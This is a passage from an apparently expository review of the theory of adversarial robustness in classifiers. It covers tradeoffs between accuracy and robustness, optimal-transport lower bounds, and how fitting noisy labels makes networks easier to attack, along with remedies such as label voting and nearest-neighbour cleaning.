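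This definition is too strict for noisy data. In the Moons dataset, Gaussian noise gives both classes some probability everywhere, so every input is ambiguous. Under this definition, the trained network's robust accuracy fell from 84.24% to almost zero on a large enough sample. On CIFAR-10, the change of definition lowered robust accuracy only from 60.12% to 54.26%.

### Tolerating a small share of failures

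A companion paper by Zhang and Sun (2024), *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, relaxes the requirement. A classifier is probabilistically robust at an input if it labels the input correctly and changes its answer on at most a share κ < 1/2 of the points within the budget.

The best classifier under this definition agrees with a local vote, meaning that its answer at each point is also its most common answer in the neighbourhood. Two nearby points have largely the same neighbours, so the result of the vote changes slowly from one point to the next. If at least a share 1 − κ of the neighbours agree, the answer therefore stays the same everywhere within a smaller distance of the input. For an l-infinity budget r and inputs with n values, this distance is

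r · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

With κ = 10%, this distance is 55% of r for inputs with two values, but only 0.05% of r for a CIFAR-10 image. Full robustness over such a tiny distance reduces accuracy only slightly, so the limit is much higher. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculated a limit of about 91%, and the best training method they tested came within a percentage point of it. They also added a vote over 100 random neighbours to classifiers from three training methods on four datasets. The vote raised probabilistic robust accuracy in all twelve cases, by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

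This standard suits random disturbances, such as noise in a camera, better than deliberate attacks, which can find errors that random sampling misses.

### Alternating stripes

Robust accuracy can be low even when the label of every input is certain. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line divided into stripes of width w, which alternate between class A and class B, with so many stripes that the ends don't matter. The Bayes error is then zero.

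Under corrupted-instance risk, a table that gives every point its correct label fails on points within r of an edge, because the attacker can push them into the next stripe. Each stripe has two edges, so the table's robust accuracy is 1 − 2r/w until it reaches zero at r = w/2. A classifier that always answers A is right on half of the points, and no attack can change its answer, so it does better than the correct table once r exceeds w/4.

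| Budget r | Correct table | Always A | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05w | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1w | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.2w | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.25w | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4w | 20% | 50% | 50% |

No other classifier does better, because we can pair points of opposite classes that are exactly 2r apart. The attacker can move both points in a pair to their midpoint, where the classifier gives a single answer, so it can be right about at most one of them. For r up to w/4, each point less than 2r to the left of an edge has a partner 2r to its right. These pairs cover a strip of width 2r on each side of every edge, which is a share 4r/w of all points. Under attack, the classifier gets at least half of these wrong, or 2r/w of all points. At r = w/4 the pairs include every point, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, and a larger attack budget cannot raise that limit.

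The constant answer does better than the table only because of how risk is defined. Its error-region risk is 1/2 + r/w for budgets r up to w/2, or 75% at r = w/4, while the table's is still zero.

The stripes also show that the formula of Zhang and Sun can give a limit that is too low. For budgets below w/2, blurring leaves the majority class of each stripe unchanged, so the formula gives a limit of 1 − 2r/w. At r = 0.4w this is 20%, but the constant classifier achieves 50%. The formula applies to a classifier that keeps the class boundaries of the blurred data, but the best robust classifier may do better by dropping some of them. The 67.5% calculated for CIFAR-10 is therefore not guaranteed to be a true limit, although this example doesn't show that it is too low, because a constant answer is right only 10% of the time on that dataset.

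### Matching points of opposite classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that the pairing argument gives the exact answer for any two equally common classes. Let M be the largest share of each class that one can pair with members of the other class at most 2r away. The lowest possible robust error is then

M / 2

For the stripes, M is 4r/w for r up to w/4, and 1 for larger r. Optimal transport is the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, moving a point of one class onto a point of the other costs 0 if they are within 2r of each other and 1 otherwise, so the lowest total cost is 1 − M.

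The pairs show that the error cannot be lower than M/2. For a finite set of inputs, a theorem about matchings by Kőnig and Egerváry implies that some classifier achieves this bound. By this theorem, the largest number of separate conflicting pairs equals the smallest number of inputs that one must discard to remove every conflict. After those inputs are discarded, a classifier can output 1 at every point within r of a remaining member of class 1, and 0 everywhere else. It is then right on all the remaining inputs under any attack.

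Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a simpler proof and derived the best classifiers for several one-dimensional distributions. They found that the best boundary can be sensitive to the budget r, as it is for the stripes, where every boundary disappears when r exceeds w/4.

The same theorem covers data that are both ambiguous and close together. Suppose two classes follow Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and 2. The Bayes error is 2.3%. An attacker can in effect shift each class toward the other by r. With r = 1, the lowest robust error is therefore the Bayes error for centres at −1 and 1, which is 15.9%. With r = 2, the centres meet and the lowest robust error is 50%.

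With more dimensions, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can differ. Bhagoji and colleagues show that an l-infinity attacker with budget r can remove the difference between the classes in every coordinate where their centres are no more than 2r apart. Suppose inputs have 101 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, and the class centres are at −2 and 2 in the first coordinate and at −0.3 and 0.3 in each of the others. By their formulas, the Bayes classifier uses all the coordinates and has an ordinary error of 0.016%, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 raises its error to 17.3%. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate. Its ordinary error is 2.3%, and its error under the same attack is 4.5%. Even a designer who knows the distribution exactly therefore has to choose between accuracy and robustness.

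Bhagoji and colleagues also applied the matching to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarially trained networks had a higher robust error than the theorem's lower bound, and the gap grew with the budget. In l-infinity distance, the pairs of classes were so well separated that the bound gave little information, which fits the class distances other researchers have measured.

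This seems to contradict the limit of 67.5% that Zhang and Sun calculated for CIFAR-10, but the two methods make opposite assumptions about images outside the dataset. The matching treats the sampled images as the only ones that exist, so it misses conflicts between images that nobody has collected. It also compared only two of the ten classes. Kernel density estimation adds imaginary images around each real one, so it may count conflicts that don't exist. Neither figure is a reliable limit for photographs in general.

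### Parity and dense sets

Parity, the odd-or-even rule that Gourdeau and colleagues used, is the extreme case of interleaving for finite inputs. If the rule counts the ones in all n bits of a string, flipping any one bit changes the class. When the attacker can flip one bit, a constant answer has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the correct rule, and no classifier can do better than the constant. To show this, each string can be paired with the one that differs from it only in the last bit. The two strings have opposite labels, and the attacker can present the same string whichever of the two is the original. The classifier's answer on that string is wrong for one of them, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 50%. The Boolean cube theorems in the previous section allow an attacker about √n flips to reach the other class from most strings, but under parity one flip is always enough.

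For continuous inputs, classes can interleave at every scale. Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and suggested that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers. The rationals are dense, so every interval contains some, but a number drawn at random from an interval is almost never rational. If adversarial inputs were like this, they would rarely appear in a test set, even though nearly every test image would have one close to it.

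The analogy also shows that two definitions of risk can give opposite results for the same classifier. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 for rational numbers and 0 for all others. A classifier that always answers 0 is right with probability 1, and its corrupted-instance risk is zero. Its error-region risk is 1 at every positive budget, because any such budget is enough to move an input to a rational number, which the classifier mislabels. At the same budgets, the correct rule has an error-region risk of zero and a corrupted-instance risk of 1.

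Density alone does not prevent robustness, though. Suppose half of the inputs are rational numbers drawn from any fixed distribution, the other half are spread evenly over the interval, and an attacker can move each input by at most r. Some finite list of rationals accounts for at least 99% of the rational inputs. A classifier can answer 1 within r of each number on this list and 0 elsewhere. As r shrinks, these intervals take up a negligible part of the line, so robust accuracy approaches at least 99.5%. For a given r, the attacker's benefit depends on how much probability the two classes have within 2r of each other, which density doesn't determine.

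Later evidence did not support the suggestion as a description of neural networks. In a 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues moved images step by step along an attack direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers instead of tiny pockets. The suggestion also faces a mathematical objection, because many networks are piecewise linear, so they divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions with one answer each. If wrong answers were dense around an image, the regions with wrong answers would have to fill almost all of the space around it, and adding random noise would produce an error immediately. Digital images form a finite set, so no class of them can be dense in the mathematical sense.

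Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, point out that any classifier that gives more than one answer on a continuous space has a boundary, so an arbitrarily small change can relabel some inputs. They conclude that the share of inputs near the boundary is what matters. They also present a small calculation as an example of regions that are dense in each other. It assigns each point (x, y) in a square to the nearest of four fixed points, measuring distance by the sum of the differences in x and y. The coordinates of each fixed point add up to 1, and none of the four has an x above 2/3 or a y above 3/4. In the corner of the square where x and y both exceed those values, all four distances therefore equal x + y − 1, and a computer's rounding errors decide which fixed point is chosen. Where there are no ties, straight lines separate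 the regions, so the example doesn't show that simple image filters produce dense classes.

### Adapting the radius to the data

The correct table scores poorly on stripes and parity, perhaps because the perturbation radius is fixed. If the true class changes within distance r of an input, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout that distance is wrong at some points. A fixed radius can also be too small for other inputs. Suppose three classes sit at positions 0, 1 and 100 on a line. Any radius above 0.5 creates a conflict between the first two, but a radius of 0.5 is much smaller than the gap between 1 and 100 allows.

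Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose neighbourhood-preserving robustness as an alternative. Their target classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input that can occur naturally, and gives any other point the label of the nearest natural input. In the example, its boundaries are at 0.5 and 50.5. They argue that this classifier makes the protected region around each input as large as possible without losing any ordinary accuracy. They also prove that, under certain conditions, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers, which label a point by a vote of nearby training examples, approach this target as the sample grows.

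Chowdhury and Urner's adaptive radius has a similar effect, since it requires a classifier's answer to stay constant around each input only as far as the best classifier's answer does. They based a training method on this idea, adding perturbed copies of each example within a distance that depends on the nearby data. They proved that when each input's label is certain, the nearest-neighbour rule still converges to the correct labels with these copies added.

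Under either target, the correct table for the stripes is perfect, because each point needs protection only up to the nearest edge, which is w/4 away on average. For parity, the adaptive radius is zero flips, so the correct rule satisfies the requirement trivially. These definitions remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness by requiring less robustness near a boundary. That is reasonable if the true class changes there, but an attacker or a noisy sensor can still move an input across the edge, and a user who needs the original input's label will still get the wrong one.

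### How the cost grows with the budget

Most real problems probably lie between clearly separated classes and fine stripes, with labels that gradually become uncertain near a boundary. For two classes of this kind, *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the regions of the best robust classifier and those of the Bayes classifier. The distance is at most of order r if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most of order √r if it may have corners. The proof assumes that both classes have continuous densities and that one class becomes more likely than the other at a steady rate with distance from the boundary, which rules out the stripes.

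The proof starts from the point where the robust classifier's region for class 1 extends farthest beyond the Bayes boundary, at distance D. Suppose we reassign a ball of radius R around this point to class 0. Class 0 is more likely there by an amount proportional to D, so the reassignment gains about D per unit of volume. It also creates new boundary for the attacker to exploit, which causes a loss of about r/R per unit of volume. Because the robust classifier is already optimal, the gain cannot exceed the loss, so D is at most of order r/R. When the boundary has corners, the ball can only be about as large as D, so D² is at most of order r. When the boundary is smooth, the ball's size need not depend on D, so D is at most of order r.

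Two of the three had earlier shown a distance of order r^(1/(d+2)) for inputs with d values. For a CIFAR-10 image and r = 0.0001, that expression is 0.997, which makes the result almost uninformative, while √r is 0.01. The new bounds still contain a constant that depends on the data and usually grows with d, but much more slowly.

Morris and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean this distance between regions, not the share of correct answers. The loss in ordinary accuracy is smaller, because the two labels are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary. Moving the boundary by a small distance δ changes the answer on a share of inputs of order δ, and each change raises the probability of error by an amount of order δ, so the total loss is at most of order δ². This bound is of order r² for a smooth boundary and r for one with corners.

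Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the cost in error rates. They compare a classifier's robust error with the Bayes error and call the difference its adversarial excess risk. For any two-class problem, this difference lies between half of the following sum and the whole of it:

(ordinary error − Bayes error) + prediction-change risk

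A robust classifier must therefore be accurate and keep its boundaries away from most inputs. These aims conflict when the label probability η crosses 1/2 many times. Zhang and colleagues call the choice "erase or retain". Suppose η rises above 1/2 and falls below it within an interval of width h, and differs from 1/2 by about h^β, where β measures how smooth η is. A classifier that ignores the change loses about h · h^β in ordinary accuracy. One that follows it has a boundary in the interval, which exposes a strip of inputs about r wide to attack. The two losses are equal when h is about r^(1/(β+1)), so intervals of about this width cause the most trouble. The same choice arises with the stripes, except that their labels are certain instead of having probabilities near 1/2.

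The total cost depends on how many such intervals the data can contain. Zhang and colleagues limit this number with a second parameter, α, which is larger when fewer inputs have a label probability near 1/2. If αβ is less than 1, the lowest achievable adversarial excess risk for the least favourable distribution is of order

r^( β(1+α)/(β+1) )

If αβ is greater than 1, it is of order r. For example, with β = 1 and α = 1/2, it is of order r^(3/4), or about 3% for r = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. This penalty remains even if the designer knows the distribution exactly.

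### Approaching the best classifier with more samples

A learner with n labelled examples has a further cost, since it has to estimate the distribution. Zhang and colleagues proved that the two costs simply add up. If η is equally smooth in all d directions, the best learner's adversarial excess risk on the least favourable distribution is of order

n^( −β(1+α)/(2β+d) ) + cost of the attack

Only the first term shrinks as the sample grows. With one-dimensional inputs, β = 1 and α = 1/2, it is n^(−1/2), which is 0.001 for a million examples. An attack with budget r = 0.0001 adds the same amount of excess risk. At a larger budget, the attack accounts for most of the excess risk, and further labels make little difference.

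The sampling term shrinks extremely slowly in many dimensions. With the same β and α and 3,072 dimensions, halving it takes about 10⁶¹⁷ times as many examples. This rate applies to data that fill the whole cube, and photographs probably vary in far fewer ways. Sample size is also a problem for Morris and colleagues, whose bounds hold for a classifier trained on a finite sample if the number of examples is roughly r^(−3d/2) for a boundary with corners, or slightly more than r^(−2d) for a smooth one. With ten dimensions and r = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁵ or 10²⁰ examples. They expect that about r^(−d) would be enough.

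A learner has to smooth its estimate of η more to approach the robust optimum than it would for ordinary accuracy. The extra smoothing removes some of the boundaries that an attacker could exploit. Zhang and colleagues built a classifier that chooses the amount of smoothing by its robust error on held-out examples. In a simulation, choosing by ordinary error instead led to a much higher prediction-change risk at large budgets. On 569 breast cancer cases with three measurements each, their classifier's average error over a range of budgets was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two kinds of adversarially trained neural network.

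With the extra smoothing, ordinary error falls more slowly as the sample grows. Zhang and colleagues proved that, over a range of budgets, no learner can achieve the best rates for both ordinary and robust error. In the one-dimensional example with r = n^(−1/2), the best robust learner's excess risk falls as n^(−3/8), but a learner that must also keep the best ordinary rate can achieve only n^(−1/3). Both go to zero because the budget shrinks as the sample grows. The ratio of the second to the first grows slowly, reaching about 1.8 at a million examples, ignoring constants.

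## Theorems and experiments on fitting wrong labels

The theorems in the previous section assumed that the designer knows the probability of every label. A learner has only the labels that annotators recorded, some of which are wrong. Large neural networks often interpolate, meaning they fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and many still classify new inputs well. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that fitting wrong labels can nevertheless make a classifier much easier to attack.

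Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the true label is always 0, and that annotators mislabel 5% of the training points as 1. A classifier can answer 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else. It fits every training label, and its ordinary error is zero because a new input almost never lands exactly on a training point. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.001 succeeds whenever a mislabelled point lies within that distance.

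| Training labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary error | Inputs within 0.001 of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 99.995% |

The theorem of Sanyal and colleagues applies to inputs with any number of dimensions and to every classifier that fits its training labels. It assumes that most of the data lie in a set of balls with radius ρ, that each ball contains inputs of only one class, and that the balls hold roughly equal shares of the data. If the training set is large enough, every ball probably contains a mislabelled example. With ten equally common balls and 5% label noise, about 1,400 training examples make this 99% likely. The classifier is wrong at each mislabelled example because it fits the wrong label. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker who can move an input by up to 2ρ can make the classifier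 wrong on every input in the balls.

### Why accuracy can survive

Most learners can't change their answer at only one point, so a wrong label also affects a region around it. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) shows how small this region can be. One of the rules it studies divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with training points at the corners. The rule labels each input using a weighted average of the corner labels, in which nearer corners generally count for more.

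If exactly one corner has a wrong label, the rule errs only where that corner has more than half the weight. This region is a half-size copy of the whole shape, so in d dimensions it fills 1/2^d of the volume. In 20 dimensions that is about one part in a million, while a rule that copies the label of the nearest training point would be wrong on about 5% of the volume. Random inputs seldom fall into such a small region, but an attacker can often reach it because it extends halfway to every other corner.

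Belkin and colleagues also proved that if there is some label noise everywhere, the errors of an interpolating classifier become dense as the training set grows. For any distance, however small, if the training set is large enough, every possible input will almost certainly be within that distance of an error. Yet the total probability of the errors can shrink to zero. They then resemble the rational numbers in the previous section's analogy, but here wrong labels create them.

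Fitting wrong labels can lower ordinary accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) proves that interpolating noisy labels can leave a classifier with an excess error that does not shrink as the sample grows. In its experiments, random labels in CIFAR-10 also lowered the networks' test accuracy, though less for wider networks.

### Experiments with injected noise

Sanyal and colleagues tested their theorem on a simple dataset of 4,000 training images, made by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST. They flipped some of the labels, trained a network, and attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in repeated small steps in the direction that raises the network's loss.

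When the added pixel noise was weak, the images in each class were nearly identical, so the network could not fit the wrong labels, and both its ordinary and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, it could use the random details of each image to fit every label. At one pixel-noise strength, the ordinary test error stayed close to zero over a range of label-noise rates while the adversarial error rose sharply. On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose much faster than ordinary error as more labels were randomised.

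They also plotted the activations in the network's last hidden layer, where most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the same true class, as the theorem predicts. Far fewer attacks succeeded after 20 iterations, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. The plot shows activations, not pixels, so it is only indirect evidence that the attacks move images toward mislabelled ones.

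Correcting the labels was not enough to make networks robust, and Sanyal and colleagues argue that the level of detail in the labels also matters. They used CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 100 narrow classes sorted into broader groups. They trained one network on the narrow classes and added up its scores within each group, and trained another directly on the groups. The first network had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation size they tried. They suggest that the finer labels led it to learn more meaningful features.

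### A bound for any distribution

The single-class balls are a strong assumption. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed it. Their bound depends on the covering number N, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together contain all the inputs, where ρ is the attacker's budget. Let η be the probability that a training label is wrong, independently for each example, and δ the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If the number of training examples is at least

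(8N/η) · ln(2N/δ)

then every classifier that fits them all has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

For N = 1,000, 5% noise and a failure chance of 1%, this comes to 160,000 × ln(200,000), or about 1.95 million examples. The proof for two classes goes as follows:

1. Take the class that holds at least half of the probability. With high probability, it supplies at least a quarter of the training examples, or 488,000.
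2. Cover this class with 1,000 balls, and discard every ball that holds less than 1/2,000 of the class. The discarded balls together hold less than half of the class, so the others cover at least half of it, which is a quarter of all inputs.
3. A random example of this class lands in a given remaining ball with a wrong label with probability at least 0.05/2,000, or 1 in 40,000. The 488,000 examples should therefore put about 12 wrong labels in the ball, and the chance of none is about 1 in 200,000.
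4. With at most 1,000 balls, the chance that any of them has no wrong label is at most 0.5%. (The rest of the 1% allows for the chance that step 1 fails.)
5. Any two points in a ball are at most ρ apart, so every input in these balls lies within the budget of a wrong label that the classifier has fitted.

Paleka and Sanyal state the result for corrupted-instance risk, but the bound also applies to error-region risk. The mislabelled points in step 3 have the same true class as the original input, so the classifier's prediction at the perturbed point is also wrong for that point's own true class.

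The theorem can also be applied to only part of the data. The minimum risk it guarantees is then lower, but it may need far fewer examples. Suppose 20% of inputs are so similar that a single ball contains them all. The general form of the bound then guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 5% with about 4,200 examples.

### Noise in a complete table

Labelling more inputs at a fixed noise rate puts the wrong labels closer together. Suppose annotators label every string of 100 bits and make independent mistakes on 5% of them. Each string has 100 neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and the chance that all 101 labels are right is 0.95¹⁰¹, or 0.6%. A classifier that copies these labels therefore has an error-region risk of 99.4% when the attacker can flip one bit. Its ordinary error is 5%, because every input is now a training example and the wrong labels no longer fall on points of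 negligible probability.

Reducing the noise gives limited protection against scattered errors, which are much more harmful than clustered ones. With one wrong label in 10,000, the risk is 1% at one flip, 40% at two and practically 100% at three, because about 167,000 strings lie within three flips of any given string. The isoperimetric bound of Diochnos and colleagues, which holds for every arrangement of the errors, guarantees only that half of all strings lie within about 21 flips of an error.

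A CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants in which no colour value differs from the original by more than one level. Even if independent mistakes affected only one label in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a typical image would have about 10⁴⁶⁶ mislabelled variants. However, a person would probably give nearly all of these variants the same label, so mistakes caused by a confusing image would be far from independent.

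### Regression and the curse of sample size

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied the same problem for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Each recorded value is the true value plus random noise. The adversarial risk is the expected squared difference between the true value at the original input and the worst prediction within the budget r. They derived the minimax risk, which is the lowest risk any learner can guarantee for every true function of a given smoothness.

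The best unrestricted learner has a risk that falls as the number of examples n grows, until only the cost of the attack remains. A learner that must fit the data has an extra cost, because the attacker can move the input to whichever training point within the budget has the largest noise. The cost depends on n·r^d, which for inputs with d values is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach:

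- If n·r^d is close to zero, the extra risk is proportional to it.
- If n·r^d is about 1 or more, the risk no longer falls to zero as the sample grows.
- If n·r^d is larger than a multiple of ln n, the risk is of order ln(n·r^d), so it increases with the sample.

Peng and Yang call this increase the "curse of sample size". In the last case, the fitted function eventually does worse than one that always predicts zero. The same rates apply to learners that fit every recorded value to within a fixed multiple of the typical noise, so fitting the data approximately does not avoid the problem. The extra error disappears if the learner may miss the recorded values by a large enough multiple of √(ln n), which is about the size of the largest noise in the sample.

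In one simulation, inputs were single numbers between −2 and 2, and the attacker could move them by 0.1. Peng and Yang compared two versions of local polynomial regression, which fits a curve to the nearby data. One version smooths over the noise. The other weights the nearest points so heavily that it fits every recorded value, but it still achieves the best possible rate for ordinary risk.

| Training examples | Adversarial risk of the smoothing version | Adversarial risk of the interpolating version |
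|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.191 | 1.233 |
| 300 | 0.121 | 2.246 |

They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 of 392 cars for training. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The adversarial error with a budget of 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, although the latter has a standard error of 1.2. Adversarial error was lowest after 20 passes and ordinary error after 30, so the best stopping point was earlier for robustness.

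The curse is weaker in higher dimensions because the training points are farther apart. With a million examples and inputs scaled from 0 to 1, the budget at which the risk stops converging is, ignoring constants, about one millionth for one-dimensional inputs and 0.25 for ten-dimensional inputs. In the car experiment, the adversarial error also grew less when the network used all seven predictors.

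### The gap between the theorems and real networks

High dimension weakens the classification theorem too. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and an l-infinity budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires about 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples. An exact count of the cubes that cover the space gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, but neither number is attainable. But in the experiments of Sanyal and colleagues, label noise clearly harmed robustness with an MNIST training set of only tens of thousands of images.

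Images may occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, which would reduce the number of examples required. Paleka and Sanyal checked whether this could explain the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Its adversarial error reached 80% at a budget of 0.001 with 70% label noise, and at a budget of 0.004 with 10% noise. If the covering number grows as (1/ρ)^k for data with k dimensions, quadrupling the budget should compensate for noise that is 4^k times rarer. The noise was seven times rarer, so k would be about 1.4, which is far lower than the number of ways photographs vary.

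A better proof could not close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal studied inputs spread evenly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. With up to 1.01^d examples (about 2 × 10¹³ for d = 3,072), some classifier fits every label, right or wrong, and has almost no adversarial risk at an l2 budget below a quarter of the sphere's radius. This classifier follows the true rule everywhere except at the mislabelled points, which are so far apart that very few inputs lie near one.

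In linear models, the effect of fitting noisy labels on robustness also depends on the setting. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that adversarial training can fit noisy labels and still reach nearly the best possible adversarial risk for moderate perturbation budgets. Their theorem requires the number of dimensions to exceed a multiple of n²·ln n. For 50,000 training images, that is about 27 billion values per image, even if the multiple is 1. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, studied linear regression without adversarial training. They proved that the smallest-norm weights that fit the noisy data are always vulnerable in the setting where their ordinary risk is low, even if the true function is robust.

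Paleka and Sanyal attribute the gap to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. In their example, the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane. One type of classifier gives the wrong answer only at the mislabelled points. Another type also gives the wrong answer along a wide bar just above each of those points, so each wrong region is shaped like a T. Both types fit the labels and give the same answers on nearly all natural inputs, but with the second type, any input below a bar is misclassified after a small upward move.

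To test whether networks behave like the second type, Paleka and Sanyal trained small ones on 50 points in three dimensions, with almost no variation in the third and 10% of the labels flipped. In each of three runs, nearly every point changed class after a move of 0.04 in the third dimension, while moves within the plane of the data caused errors from a much smaller area. The experiment is small, but it suggests how a few wrong labels can create adversarial examples for many inputs. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the number of examples needed for a constant adversarial risk grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions.

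### Random, malicious and human mistakes

The theorems above assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. An attacker who can choose which labels to corrupt would do more harm with the same number of wrong labels, but Paleka and Sanyal proved that this advantage is limited. Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 wrong labels to a training set of 20,000 and makes 80% of inputs vulnerable at some budget. By their formula, a training set of about 576,000 examples with 5% random label noise will make at least 40% of inputs vulnerable at twice that budget, with 99% probability.

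Mistakes confined to unusual inputs can be much less harmful. In another of their examples, half of the data lie in a few common groups and the other half in a very large number of rare ones. With random noise, any classifier that fits the labels soon has a constant adversarial risk. If the same number of mistakes fall only in the rare groups, each one makes only a negligible share of inputs vulnerable, and some classifier can fit them all while keeping adversarial risk low. This protection ends once the training set is large enough to put wrong labels throughout the rare groups, because the theorem then applies to them too. A complete table with independent mistakes would already have wrong labels throughout those groups.

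Human mistakes seem to follow this milder pattern. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit three versions of the CIFAR-10 labels: the originals, labels from human annotators (about 9% of which were wrong), and the originals with the same rate of random noise. Random noise increased adversarial error more than human mistakes did, and the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the originals. The images that people mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores, meaning a network was unlikely to get them right unless it had trained on them. This suggests they were unusual examples of their classes.

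### Voting on repeated labels

One remedy is to ask several people about each input and record the majority answer. If each person is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong 0.7% of the time and the majority of five 0.12%. For the table of 100-bit strings, this lowers the risk at one flip from 99.4% to 52% with three people and 11% with five.

Enough votes would remove this kind of noise. Although the table has about 10³⁰ entries, about 90 votes per string make it 99% likely that every majority is right. The number of votes needed per entry grows only with the logarithm of the table's size, so about 20,500 votes per image would be enough even for all possible CIFAR-10 images, but there are too many images to label.

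Voting can't remove mistakes that most people share. The human labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment already came from a vote among three annotators, and about 9% were still wrong. Paleka and Sanyal put the error rate at about 40% for the corresponding CIFAR-100 labels. As more people vote on an ambiguous input, the majority answer slowly approaches that of the best possible classifier. If 60% of people call a blurred digit a 1, it takes about 130 votes to make 1 the majority answer with 99% probability, and the Bayes error remains.

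Rare but correctly labelled examples keep their labels under this method because people vote on each input separately. The main drawback is the labour required, but the majority is also most likely to be wrong on rare examples, since people tend to mislabel unusual images.

### Averaging over neighbours

A learner can also combine labels from different inputs. The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the most common label among the k closest training examples. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) proved that if k is fixed and labels are noisy near an input, the distance from that input to one the rule classifies differently shrinks to zero as the training set grows. With 5% noise, a vote of five neighbours is wrong only 0.12% of the time, but a large training set puts thousands of separate groups of five near every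 input, and some of these will have a wrong majority.

If k instead grows at least as fast as √(d·n·ln n), the rule becomes as robust as the Bayes classifier. At this rate, the votes are accurate in every neighbourhood, so an attacker cannot find one with a wrong majority. Voting corrects independent label noise as long as the correct label is the most common one throughout each neighbourhood, but it does not correct mistakes that affect a whole region of similar inputs.

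Wang and colleagues note that such a k is too high to use in practice. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 41,000 neighbours, ignoring its constant, but each class has only 5,000 images. With a billion images it gives about 8 million, or 0.8% of them. A correctly labelled group of fewer than about 4 million images would then lose the vote if the surrounding images belonged to another class, so this method can misclassify rare examples unless the training set is enormous.

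They therefore designed a version that uses neighbours only to clean the training set. It first keeps each example whose label agrees with a clear majority of its neighbours, provided that all the examples within distance r also have that majority label. It then removes the fewest other examples needed to ensure that no two remaining examples with different labels are within r of each other. It gives each new input the label of the nearest remaining example. The cleaning keeps rare examples that are far from other classes, but it also keeps isolated examples with wrong labels. The robustness guarantee covers only regions with plenty of data.

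In experiments on two datasets, with two and seven values per input, this method withstood attacks better than the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule and a version with adversarial examples added to its training data. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 values per image and 2,000 training images, it did slightly worse against small perturbations and better against large ones.

### Training that leaves some labels unfitted

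Neural networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones. Many methods use this to filter noisy data, treating examples whose loss stays low as correctly labelled, as *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes. Stopping training early has a similar effect, as Sanyal and colleagues' results at 20 iterations showed. Another approach is to penalise memorisation during training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested such a penalty on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. The network fitted fewer of the wrong labels but still fitted most of the correct ones, and its ordinary test accuracy improved.

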